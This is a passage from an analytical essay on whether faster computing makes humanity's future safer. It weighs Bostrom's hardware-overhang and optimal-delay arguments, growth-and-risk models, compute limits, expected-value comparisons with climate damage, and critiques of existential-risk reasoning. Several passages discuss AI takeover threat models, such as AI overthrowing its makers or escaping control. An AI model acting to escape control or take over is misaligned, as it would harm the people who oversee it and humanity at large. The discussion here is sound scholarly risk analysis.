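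More recently, governments seem to have gained the advantage. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that about 65% of non-violent revolutions succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% of those after 2010. One reason could be digital surveillance, and another could be that movements now use social media to gather crowds without building the organisation they need to survive a crackdown. But governments also learned from earlier revolutions, so computing may not have caused the decline.

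A regime that its citizens cannot remove could still end by losing a war, going bankrupt or splitting when its leader dies. The most worrying case is a worldwide regime with no foreign rivals, whose police and soldiers are mostly machines. No government has come close to concentrating that much power.

### Indirect risks and "Silicon Boundaries"

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can make an existential catastrophe more likely without becoming generally intelligent or causing the catastrophe itself. They call AI a "risk factor", a term they take from Ord. His usual example is a war between great powers, which might not destroy humanity but could lead governments to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones. Similarly, competition over AI could increase tension between countries, and false information could stop voters from agreeing on how to respond to a pandemic or climate change.

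Even a modest indirect effect would matter. Suppose again that dangers other than AI carry a 9.5% risk of extinction over a century. If computing makes them all a fifth more likely in any given year, the risk rises to 11.3%, and if it makes them a fifth less likely, the risk falls to 7.7%. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not judge which is closer to the truth. They acknowledge that AI could also help people deal with existential risks, but deliberately leave out most of those benefits. They tentatively give priority to AI's effect on relations between states, because it influences five of their six sources of risk, and less priority to surveillance, which influences one. This ranking is weak because one strong influence can matter more than five slight ones, as they largely admit.

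The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops the idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), which contrasts a sudden takeover by AI with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from another shock. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and Douglas describe is similar, though it depends on more capable AI.

In 2026, Thomä and Caldecott extended this kind of reasoning from AI to computing in general. Their proposal, published at Oxford University, is modelled on the planetary limits that environmental scientists use. It defines "Silicon Boundaries" as thresholds beyond which AI and related technologies add more to social instability than their benefits justify. Crossing one could cause sudden and perhaps irreversible change. They list more than thirty possible boundaries in nine categories, including reliable information, political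 stability, security, health and the environment.

They have not yet set any of the thresholds, but they describe four possible futures. In the "Luddite" scenario, regulation and public resistance limit both the technology and its harms, and investors lose money. In the "Icarus" scenario, unrestrained growth causes social breakdown and the expected benefits never arrive. In the "Gilded Cage" scenario, technology keeps the peace, but people are divided into winners and losers. In the "Goldilocks" scenario, the benefits outweigh the harms.

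The comparison with planetary limits is seriously flawed because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whatever its source, while the same chips can forecast storms or track dissidents. Thomä and Caldecott accept this and suggest that society might limit computing for personal consumption while expanding it for health care. They also define a boundary by weighing benefits against harms, so finding one would first require settling much of the dispute about whether computing does more harm than good. Their proposal is more useful as a list of what to measure, such as trust in information or the number of organisations that depend on one supplier, than as a limit on the world's computing power.

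## Would slower progress in computing make the future safer?

Faster computers protect people from some dangers and bring others closer, so it isn't obvious that a slower pace would be safer. Bostrom considered this question for hardware in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked about the marginal effect of better chips and answered mainly from the standpoint of all future generations.

### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

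Faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control it. On slow machines, developers would have to understand intelligence well enough to build it efficiently, but fast ones let them succeed with cruder methods, adjusting a huge system until it works without knowing why. Today's AI fits this description quite well. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes neural networks as mostly enormous sets of numbers that nobody can interpret.

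More hardware also means a larger hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that a new AI method could use at once. If someone found the right method when fast computers were already plentiful, thousands of copies of the new system could soon be running. *Superintelligence 27* summarises the argument that people would then have less opportunity to respond and less chance of limiting how much hardware the system could reach. Cheap computing power also gives small projects a better chance against large ones, and Bostrom expected small projects to care less about safety.

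Bostrom also saw some advantages in faster hardware progress. A sudden jump could put one project far enough ahead to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. He calls such a dominant power a "singleton". But a singleton could also be a tyranny that nobody could remove. Hardware had also made the internet possible, and with it much of the research on AI risk, but he thought existing hardware was probably good enough for that research.

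The point about small projects has held up least well so far. AlexNet's three creators trained it on two gaming graphics cards, while a leading AI supercomputer now costs billions of dollars. Cheaper chips still help smaller groups reach the leaders' current level a few years later, by which time the leaders may or may not have learned how to make AI at that level safe.

### State risk and step risk

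Whether delay makes humanity safer also depends on what else could go wrong in the meantime. State risk is danger that builds up with each year spent in a vulnerable situation. *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect it. Step risk is danger that comes with a single transition, such as the arrival of general AI. Delay adds to state risk, and it lowers step risk only if people use the time to prepare.

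If existential risks other than AI total 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. On risk alone, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of the AI transition by more than that, for instance from 10% to below about 9%.

Bostrom's 2026 paper includes a formula for the best length of delay. Let $p$ be the risk of launching superintelligence now, and $r$ the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. Let $m$ be the yearly risk of death while waiting, and $n$ the yearly risk after a successful launch. The best delay is

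$$t = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p\,(m+r)}{m-n}\right)$$

or no delay if the result is negative. Bostrom applies it to people now alive, with $m$ at 2.5% a year, mostly from age and disease, and $n$ at about 0.07%. The same formula works on the impersonal view if $m$ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and a successful launch ends that danger, so that $n$ is zero. The table assumes that safety work cuts the risk of launching by 10% a year.

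| Risk of launching now | Impersonal view, other risks 0.1% a year | Impersonal view, other risks 1% a year | Only people now alive count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | no delay | no delay |
| 20% | 29 years | 8 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 38 years | 17 years | 9 years |

Two people who agree that launching now carries a 20% risk could therefore disagree by almost three decades about the best date if only one of them counts future generations. The best date also depends on the assumed 10% a year. If safety work achieved almost nothing, waiting would only add state risk, and the formula would give no delay.

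### Is a slower world a safer one?

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technology as a whole usually makes a catastrophe more likely in the long run. In their simplest model, each level of technology $A$ carries a yearly danger $\delta(A)$, and humanity faces that danger for as long as it stays at that level. If $v(A)$ is the speed at which technology moves through the level, the total is

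$$\int \frac{\delta(A)}{v(A)}\,dA$$

Suppose, to use invented figures, that for a period many people can design a virus but few can detect one early, and that this carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18% if technology takes 40 years to get through this period, and under 10% if it takes 20. Stopping in the middle would be worst, because the yearly risk would continue indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

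Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Danger may therefore rise and then fall as an economy develops, as some kinds of pollution have. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

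This result depends on all technologies speeding up together. If dangerous technologies speed up but protective policies don't, acceleration can make a catastrophe certain in the model where survival had been possible. Faster progress also doesn't necessarily reduce step risks, which come with each new invention. If each invention is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, inventing faster only brings the same risks forward, while stopping avoids the later ones.

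Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a good reason not to halt progress in general, but a much weaker reason to want faster chips, because computing can advance faster than laws and treaties.

### Replies to Bostrom

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, recorded two objections from a colleague, Kenzi Amodei. Amodei agreed that people probably shouldn't celebrate advances in hardware, but thought Bostrom might be underestimating the dangers that come before AI. Astronomers can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars, yet nobody has seen signs of another civilisation. So there must be at least one step, known as the Great Filter, that almost nothing gets past on the way from a lifeless planet to a civilisation spreading through space.

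If the Filter lies ahead, humanity will probably fail to pass it too. But AI that overthrew its makers and spread across the stars would be as visible as its makers would have been, so AI of that kind probably isn't the Filter. Amodei concluded that people should worry more about all other dangers, including those nobody has thought of. In the table, this would mean moving from the 0.1% column towards the 1% column or beyond, where long delays are harder to justify.

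But the Filter may already be behind us, because life may begin so rarely that this alone explains why we see no sign of it elsewhere. Amodei placed the Filter in the future using anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. One reader of *Superintelligence 27* pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then stay on their planet.

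Even if the Filter lies ahead, hurrying might not help. Other civilisations presumably had the chance to hurry too, and we see no sign that any of them got past it. The unknown danger could also be a step risk, such as a discovery that every advanced civilisation eventually makes, in which case faster computers would bring it closer.

Amodei also objected that we can't know when we have enough hardware. People probably felt they had enough machines in the 1800s and plenty of computation in the 1960s. Events since 2014 support her, because AI weather forecasting and accurate protein prediction both came later and needed a lot of computing power. But Bostrom was talking only about hardware for communication and deliberation, and people could already make video calls and share documents in 2014. Her objection also applies to harms, because we can't foresee all the dangers of more computing either.

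People who take the person-affecting view have a more direct reason to want faster progress: everyone now alive is going to die, and better technology might save some of them. Grace accepted this but noted that the argument weakens as other prospects improve, because people with even a modest chance of a very long life have much more to lose in a catastrophe.

Bostrom's later work partly supports her view. If people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because people would be no more likely to die in those 50 years than in ten years now. In his more detailed models, the prospect of such medicine lengthens the best pause by less, partly because he assumes that people care less about distant years.

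In 2026 he generally advised moving quickly towards general AI and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before using it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of argument for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The advice is also hard to reconcile with wanting faster chips. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Cheaper chips help competitors catch up, which shortens the time available for such a pause. Bostrom thinks the leader is only a few months ahead at present.

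Here Bostrom does not withdraw his 2014 verdict, which concerned the impersonal view. He had planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence from that view too, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

### How much overhang is left?

In 2014 few of the world's computers ran neural networks, so a better method could have spread to a huge amount of other hardware. AI companies now use most of the suitable chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a scenario in which a leading AI company devotes half of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety and the rest to customers. If such a company found a much better method and moved all its compute to capability research, it would only double the compute for that research.

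This makes one sort of surprise less likely, but a better method could still let existing chips do much more. If it needed only a hundredth of the compute, each of the world's AI chips could suddenly do the work of a hundred, and there are far more of these chips than in 2014.

In an earlier session of the reading group, *Superintelligence 6*, a reader questioned whether hardware overhang could explain a sudden jump in AI capability. If there is spare hardware, the reader argued, slightly weaker systems should already be using it, so something else has to explain why the new system can do what the old ones couldn't. The objection is stronger today because weaker systems do use most of the hardware. A sudden jump would now have to come mainly from a better method.

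A pause in AI could create a new overhang. Companies would keep installing chips, so a lab that paused would reach each later level of ability with more compute than it would have without the pause, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out. Bostrom fears that progress could be explosive after the pause, in a society with no experience of intermediate systems. By this argument, slowing the growth of computing power as well would make a pause in AI safer.

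Gan shows how the extra chips could instead be useful. If compute quadruples in a year, a lab that waits a year can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. In Gan's scenario, a policy of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

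These numbers are only as reliable as their inputs. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Someone would also have to hold the lab to its old schedule, or it could use the extra chips to go faster.

The model does show a gap in Bostrom's argument. Slower hardware helps if safety mainly requires time for people to think, argue and write laws. But researchers also need chips to test large AI models and examine how they work. If safety depends mostly on such experiments, slower chips would delay progress on safety along with everything else. Society would then spend longer living with imperfect models and be no better prepared for the next ones.

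Slowing all hardware would also be a blunt way to delay AI. Chips a decade behind ours would probably have delayed today's AI by more than three years, but weather forecasters, drug researchers and everyone else would have had to use them too. Narrower measures might achieve more with less harm to other fields.

### Speeding up protection

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002 for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. In computing, this could mean more money for provably secure software, early detection of viruses and methods for examining neural networks, and less for chips designed to train ever larger models. The rest of computing would lose little except some funding and researchers.

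*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years of differential development, which changes the order in which technologies arrive, could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world. But it is hard to get anyone to do it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, treats this as a problem of making a liberal society's values and institutions, especially the market, favour protective technology. Customers pay for faster chips, but most of the benefit of preventing a pandemic goes to people who pay nothing for it.

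It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether attacker or defender, and research into how neural networks work could help developers build more capable ones.

Better safety methods could even lead someone to launch a dangerous system sooner. In the formula for delay, $m$ is high for a government that fears losing a war, so it would accept a larger risk from AI than would be best for humanity. A discovery that lowers the risk from 30% to 15% might be enough to persuade it to launch.

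### Giving up research

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought scientists should give up the most dangerous lines of research, even if this meant refusing the work themselves. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and the budget of a large government, but far smaller groups might be able to misuse the new technologies. He also feared that computers would become more intelligent than people.

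The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked whether Joy would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling their treatments because someone might misuse the same technology. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision for leaving out how society would respond. The legal scholar John McGinnis later argued that bans on research into general AI would fail because such research is easy to hide and has many harmless uses. Individual scientists who refused to take part would face pressure from governments, the temptation of profit, and uncertainty about which work would turn out to be harmful.

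AlexNet, which was trained on graphics cards made for video games, is a good example of that uncertainty. In 2000 few people would have classed such cards as dangerous AI research, and a ban broad enough to cover them would have stopped much of computing. A ban on neural networks alone would have been easier to define, but it would also have prevented today's best weather forecasts and protein predictions, and any country that ignored it would have been the only one developing the technology.

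Joy's proposal would work best where a dangerous line of research is easy to recognise and has few other uses. Some research on viruses may meet those conditions, but very little computing research does.

### Limiting compute for AI

Aguirre's proposal leaves most research alone and limits the hardware that AI can use. He is worried about systems that act independently, can handle almost any subject, and match or exceed the best humans. He would allow powerful AI tools that lack at least one of these three properties. Developers would have to report how much compute they used, and governments would set hard limits on the compute used to train a model and to run it. Companies that built systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm.

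Security features in AI chips would help enforce the limits, much as phones already restrict what software can do. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make the specialised hardware.

If governments applied the rules only to AI chips, most computing would be barely affected. Payroll systems, web browsers and video games could run as before. Cloud companies would have to keep records of what their customers did, and chipmakers would have to redesign their products. The rules would hinder AI research more. A strict limit on running AI could have ruled out the huge effort that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, even though the proof endangered nobody.

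A country might cheat on limits like these, or exempt its armed forces and move AI development into secret military programmes. To catch cheats, governments might build a system of control that outlasts the danger, which Bostrom warns could push the world towards totalitarianism. A temporary limit could also become permanent and deprive people of AI's largest benefits.

Limits on compute might also stop working, because what counts as a large amount keeps changing. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a ban holds until ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous models, and then nobody can control them. Governments would have to extend the rules from data centres to home computers, and the harm to the rest of computing would no longer be small.

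Slower chips would do little to prevent this. If chips gave 26% more performance per dollar each year, as AI supercomputers recently have, a task that takes a hundred chips today would fit on one chip of the same price in about 20 years. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would make that possible in just over four years. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research into better AI algorithms as well as large computers. Such a ban might keep the limits effective for longer, but inspectors would find this research much harder to detect than a data centre.

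## Can everyday benefits, climate damage and extinction risk be added up?

Choosing between faster and slower computing means comparing things as different as better weather forecasts and a slightly higher chance of extinction. Adding them up requires a common unit. Years of good life are convenient because an early death shortens life, and people can say how many extra years they would value as much as some other improvement.

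### The expected-value formula

The net effect of computing is the expected value of the world with it, minus the expected value of the baseline:

$$\Delta = \sum_i p_i V_i - \sum_i q_i W_i$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are again the probabilities of development path $i$ on the present course and under the baseline, and $V_i$ and $W_i$ are the path's values in those two cases, in years of good life. The two values can differ. For example, if AI levels off, a world with more computing would still have better forecasts. A value can be negative, for instance if most people lived under a tyranny so cruel that they would have been better off never existing. If $\Delta$ is positive, computing does more good than harm compared with the baseline.

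Everyday benefits and climate damage mostly change the values, while the dangers of AI mostly change the probabilities. Here is an illustrative example with only two paths, survival and extinction. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and suppose they have 40 years left on average, or 332 billion years in total. Computing gives each of them the equivalent of one extra good year, a gain of 8.3 billion years, but it also makes it more likely that everyone dies soon. The added risk that cancels the gain is

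$$x^* = \frac{\text{years gained}}{\text{years lost in extinction}} = \frac{8.3}{332} = 2.5\%$$

(The exact figure is 2.4%, because extinction would also destroy the extra year.)

If we also count 100 billion future people living 80 years each, extinction would destroy another 8,000 billion years of life. If the gain stays the same, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. It rises again if computing also benefits future people.

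| Who counts | Who gains a year | Years gained | Years at stake | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | People now alive | 8.3 billion | 332 billion | 2.5% |
| Present and future people | People now alive | 8.3 billion | 8,332 billion | 0.1% |
| Present and future people | Everyone | 108.3 billion | 8,332 billion | 1.3% |

These thresholds apply to the net change in extinction risk, so computing can offset some of the risk from AI by reducing other risks. If computing lowered those other risks over a century from 9.5% to 7.7%, AI could add about two percentage points before the sum in the second row turned negative. If computing raised them to 11.3%, that sum would be negative even if AI added no risk.

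Computing's ordinary benefits are plausibly worth one year of life per person, at least in rich countries. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. If computing supplies a third of economic growth of 2% a year, incomes over the next 40 years will average about 15% more than they would without it. An extra 15% of annual consumption for 40 years adds up to six years' consumption, which is worth one year of life. This rough calculation leaves out free services, which would raise the figure, and the alternatives people would have used without computers, which would lower it.

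How much risk computing adds depends on what it is compared with. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or something equally bad, and computing adds all of that risk compared with a world that never had computers. If slower chips would lower the risk to 4%, faster chips add only one percentage point, but they also bring only part of computing's benefit. If that part is a tenth of a year per person, the threshold for people now alive is 0.25%. The risk from faster chips would exceed that, even though computing as a whole might pass the test.

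### Adding climate damage

In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), Daniel Bressler estimated that one extra person would die by 2100 for every 4,434 tonnes of CO2 emitted in 2020. He counted only deaths from changes in temperature, not from floods, failed harvests or war, and assumed that the world would do little to cut emissions. His estimates for the same 4,434 tonnes ranged from three extra deaths to about three-quarters of a life saved.

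Computing's direct footprint is one to two billion tonnes a year. At 1.5 billion tonnes a year for 40 years, Bressler's figure implies about 13.5 million deaths. If each person who dies loses 40 years of life, which is probably too many because heat mostly kills older people, the total loss is 540 million years. That is about 6.5% of the gain in the example, and subtracting it lowers the threshold for people now alive from 2.5% to 2.3%. Strictly, the loss to subtract is smaller on the person-affecting view, because some of those who die will be people not yet born, whose existence may depend on what we do.

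A 0.16% chance that everyone now alive dies would equal the climate damage in expected years of life lost. For someone who thinks computing adds a 5% risk of extinction, the expected loss from extinction is therefore about 30 times as large as the climate damage, or nearly 800 times as large if future people count too, so climate damage hardly affects their verdict.

Climate damage matters much more to people who think, like Yann LeCun, that the risk of extinction from AI is effectively zero, and to anyone who assesses computing without AI. It also matters for uses of computing that bring little benefit. Indirect effects could make the damage several times larger. If computing caused a tenth of the world's emissions by making production cheaper, the same calculation gives about 45 million deaths over 40 years and a loss of 1.8 billion years of life, more than a fifth of the gain.

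These figures assume that society survives climate change largely intact. If emissions from computing made a permanent collapse one percentage point more likely, the expected loss could reach 83 billion years of life, counting future people, which is far more than the loss from heat deaths. No one has a reliable estimate of those emissions' effect on the risk of collapse.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

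The value of extra income depends on how much people already have. Jones built this into a model of AI and existential risk. He measures the well-being of someone who consumes an amount $c$ each year as

$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ determines how quickly extra income loses its value. When $\gamma$ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of $c$, and each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When $\gamma$ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much. In both cases well-being cannot exceed $\bar u$, however rich people become. Jones chooses $\bar u$ so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at today's level.

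He then supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year for good, but first carries a single risk of killing everyone. If $U_0$ is total well-being without AI and $U_{AI}$ is total well-being if AI goes well, the highest acceptable risk is

$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_0}{U_{AI}}$$

Jones also considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and one that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

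| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite income | Infinite income, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite income justifies only a small extinction risk when $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, because people in rich countries are already fairly close to the most wellbeing that income can provide. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the years gained by someone who would otherwise die of cancer don't lose value the way extra goods do.

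In a simpler version, AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year for as long as people use it. With $\gamma$ at 1, the best choice is to continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached one in three. With $\gamma$ at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, they should stop immediately for both values of $\gamma$. Jones made up these two yearly risks and chose a generous growth rate, and he doesn't claim to know whether society should stop AI.

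The model can also give a threshold for computing's ordinary contribution to growth. If computing supplies a third of 2% annual growth and nothing else changes, the highest acceptable risk is 4.8% for $\gamma = 1$, 1.5% for $\gamma = 2$ and 0.8% for $\gamma = 3$. The 2.5% in the earlier example falls within this range.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower Jones's thresholds. With infinite income and $\gamma$ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the longer lives of all later generations also count for more. Part of this increase comes from assuming that birth rates stay the same, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, where the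 number of births each year is fixed, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

It is hard to say whose $\gamma$ society should use, because poor people gain more from extra income than rich people and might reasonably accept more risk from the same technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cautions that models like this one use a number that describes how individuals trade consumption between different times to calculate how much existential risk humanity should accept. Humanity might reasonably be more careful than that number implies. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse.

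The model also allows only two choices, using AI or not, and leaves out waiting until it is safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers another option, developing AI but spending money to make it safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and spending could remove up to half of it, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations. No spending is justified in some scenarios where the risk is low or safety measures are ineffective.

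### Effects nobody can foresee

All these sums cover only effects that somebody has thought of. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that such effects are a tiny part of what our actions cause. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, he reasoned that many actions affect which people will exist, and those people's actions affect who exists after them, so the consequences multiply for centuries in ways nobody can predict. He concluded that a moral theory based on consequences can't guide us.

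In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them conceive a different child that day than they otherwise would have. Everything those children do is then a consequence of the help. These distant effects don't fade away, and they are very unlikely to cancel out exactly.

But Greaves thinks these effects do cancel out in expectation. Helping the old lady might lead to a dictator in the next century, but so might leaving her at the kerb, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to. Lenman objected that having no reason to favour either outcome is a bad basis for probabilities. If you know nothing about a book's colour, for instance, you might give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because you can think of ten colours. Greaves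 replies that this kind of reasoning needs limits but that people can't do without it. Doctors rely on something similar when they interpret medical trials.

*Clues for Consequentialists* offers a statistical defence, arguing that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that this gives us reason to follow them, even though we can't trace the effects of each act. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, adds that consequences could matter even if we couldn't track them.

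Greaves sees a harder problem when we have real reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. More computing raises the same problem, because it might bring dangerous AI before anyone can control it, but it might also help people get past a period when viruses are easier to make than to detect. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) denies that these cases are different in kind from the case of the old lady, and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.

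One response is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose the evidence fits anything from a fall of one percentage point in extinction risk to a rise of three. If computing does net harm only when it raises the risk by more than 2.5 points, it does good over most of this range and harm over the rest. Greaves considers several rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits any choice unless some alternative is better on every estimate in the range, so it would permit both faster and slower computing. A strict rule permits a choice only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so it would permit neither.

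Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in a 2026 online summary, also called *Cluelessness*. He argues that we understand the total consequences of our actions so poorly that no action is preferable on impartial grounds. One commenter answered that people should then do whatever they were already going to do, since the argument doesn't make any alternative look better. Another replied that the argument, if right, also removes their reason for choosing that action. DiGiovanni points out that people can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion. A competition for objections drew 76 essays, but *Results cluelessness critiques competition* reports that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed". DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is weak evidence that the objections fail.

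People may have to settle for a best guess, and Greaves allows that this may be the right approach. But estimates of computing's long-run effect often switch between net harm and net benefit when the weights change slightly, and such estimates are a poor basis for a confident verdict.

### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

The example's figure of 100 billion future people is small for this literature. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, cite a calculation by Bostrom that allows a 1% chance of 10<sup>54</sup> future people. If each of them lives 80 years, the threshold falls to roughly one in 10<sup>44</sup>. Even a very slight suspicion that computing makes extinction more likely would then outweigh all the benefits it has ever brought.

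However, most of the people in such estimates would be simulations running on computers. They could never exist in a world that gave up computing, so the same enormous number also counts in computing's favour. The answer would depend on two speculative probabilities, and weather forecasts, climate deaths and jobs would make no difference.

Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and promises to bring his victim a million dollars in exchange for a wallet holding $10. If the victim thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that the mugger will keep his word, the promise is worth $100 on average, and handing over the wallet seems rational. If the victim is more doubtful, the mugger can promise more money so that the exchange still seems rational.

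One of the two solutions Naudé mentions is to put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, so that a mugger can't overcome every doubt with a bigger promise. Jones's formula limits the value for each person when $\gamma$ is above 1, but it doesn't limit the total as the number of people grows. Someone would have to choose a limit for the total too, and that choice could determine whether computing is judged to do more harm than good.

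The other is to ignore very small probabilities, but it is unclear where to set the cutoff. A large risk can also consist of many small ones. If 100 million chip purchases together cause a 5% risk of extinction, each purchase adds about one chance in two billion. A rule that ignores each purchase's risk therefore ignores the whole 5%.

Defenders of work on AI risk usually reply that the risk isn't tiny. Cremer and Kemp rightly say that this doesn't address the general problem, but it is still a fair answer to many calculations about computing. In the example that counts only people now alive, an extinction risk of a few per cent is enough to decide the result. The reply does depend on estimates of AI risk, which are opinions, being roughly right.

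### What Cremer and Kemp object to

Cremer and Kemp think the study of existential risk relies too heavily on what they call the "techno-utopian approach". People who take this approach hope technology will lead to better, posthuman lives, aim to create as much total well-being as possible, and believe the far future matters most. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people share these values. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad view that only consequences determine what is right.

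They object that Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe builds in these values, because it includes any permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. A future in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years with little further progress would therefore count as a catastrophe, as extinction would.

Suppose the present course has a 95% chance of a prosperous world worth 100 and a 5% chance of extinction, worth 0, while a course without advanced computing is certain to produce a stable, modest world worth $s$. The present course has an expected value of 95, so it is better only if $s$ is below 95. Someone who considers the modest world nearly worthless because it has lost its potential will strongly favour computing. A follower of Herman Daly might put $s$ at 98 and reach the opposite conclusion from the same probabilities.

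They accept that expected value can be useful in theory but think it works badly when probabilities are low and highly uncertain. A figure such as Toby Ord's one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century looks scientific, but nobody knows how to check it. Researchers also tend to study hazards one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone, whereas disaster specialists also look at how vulnerable people are and how they respond. A volcanic eruption, for example, might do far more damage if it also disabled a system that was artificially cooling the planet.

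Measures against existential risk can cause harm. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments may use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers, as the United States used the nuclear threat to justify giving one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons. They also dispute the assumption that nobody can stop a powerful technology, citing a 1976 treaty that banned military weather modification and, they think, curtailed further research. They want researchers to separate scientific estimates of risk from judgements about what future is worth having, and a much wider range of people to make those judgements.

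Most of these criticisms are reasons to change the inputs. Researchers can give a modest, stable world a high value, include scenarios in which hazards combine, and subtract the harm done by emergency powers. Stating the numbers also lets critics challenge them, which is harder when an official just calls a risk acceptable. Wider public debate would help to choose the values, but people living now might give too little weight to later generations, who can't take part. People also can't determine by vote how likely an AI system is to escape control.

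### Should anyone want a single figure?

Some critics would reject a single total even if every input were accurate. Luccioni and colleagues call it inadequate to ask whether AI is "net positive or net negative for the climate", because AI's effects depend on the surrounding markets, policies and habits. An AI system that makes driving cheaper might reduce emissions in a city with a strict carbon limit and raise them in a city without one.

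A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the climate example, 13.5 million people die early while 8.3 billion people gain the equivalent of a year each, so the total benefit outweighs the harm by about fifteen to one. Many of the dead would come from hot, poor countries and might hardly have used a computer. Someone who believes that people may not sacrifice strangers' lives for their own comfort will find this unacceptable at any ratio. It is also hard to say how many years of life would make up for losing one's privacy or the right to vote.

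The sum can include some of these concerns. It can treat a city with a carbon limit and a city without one as separate paths. It can also give extra weight to harm that people suffer because of other people's choices, and a weight of more than about fifteen would make the bargain above a bad one. If some rights must never be traded, governments can rule out any policy that violates them and compare only the rest.

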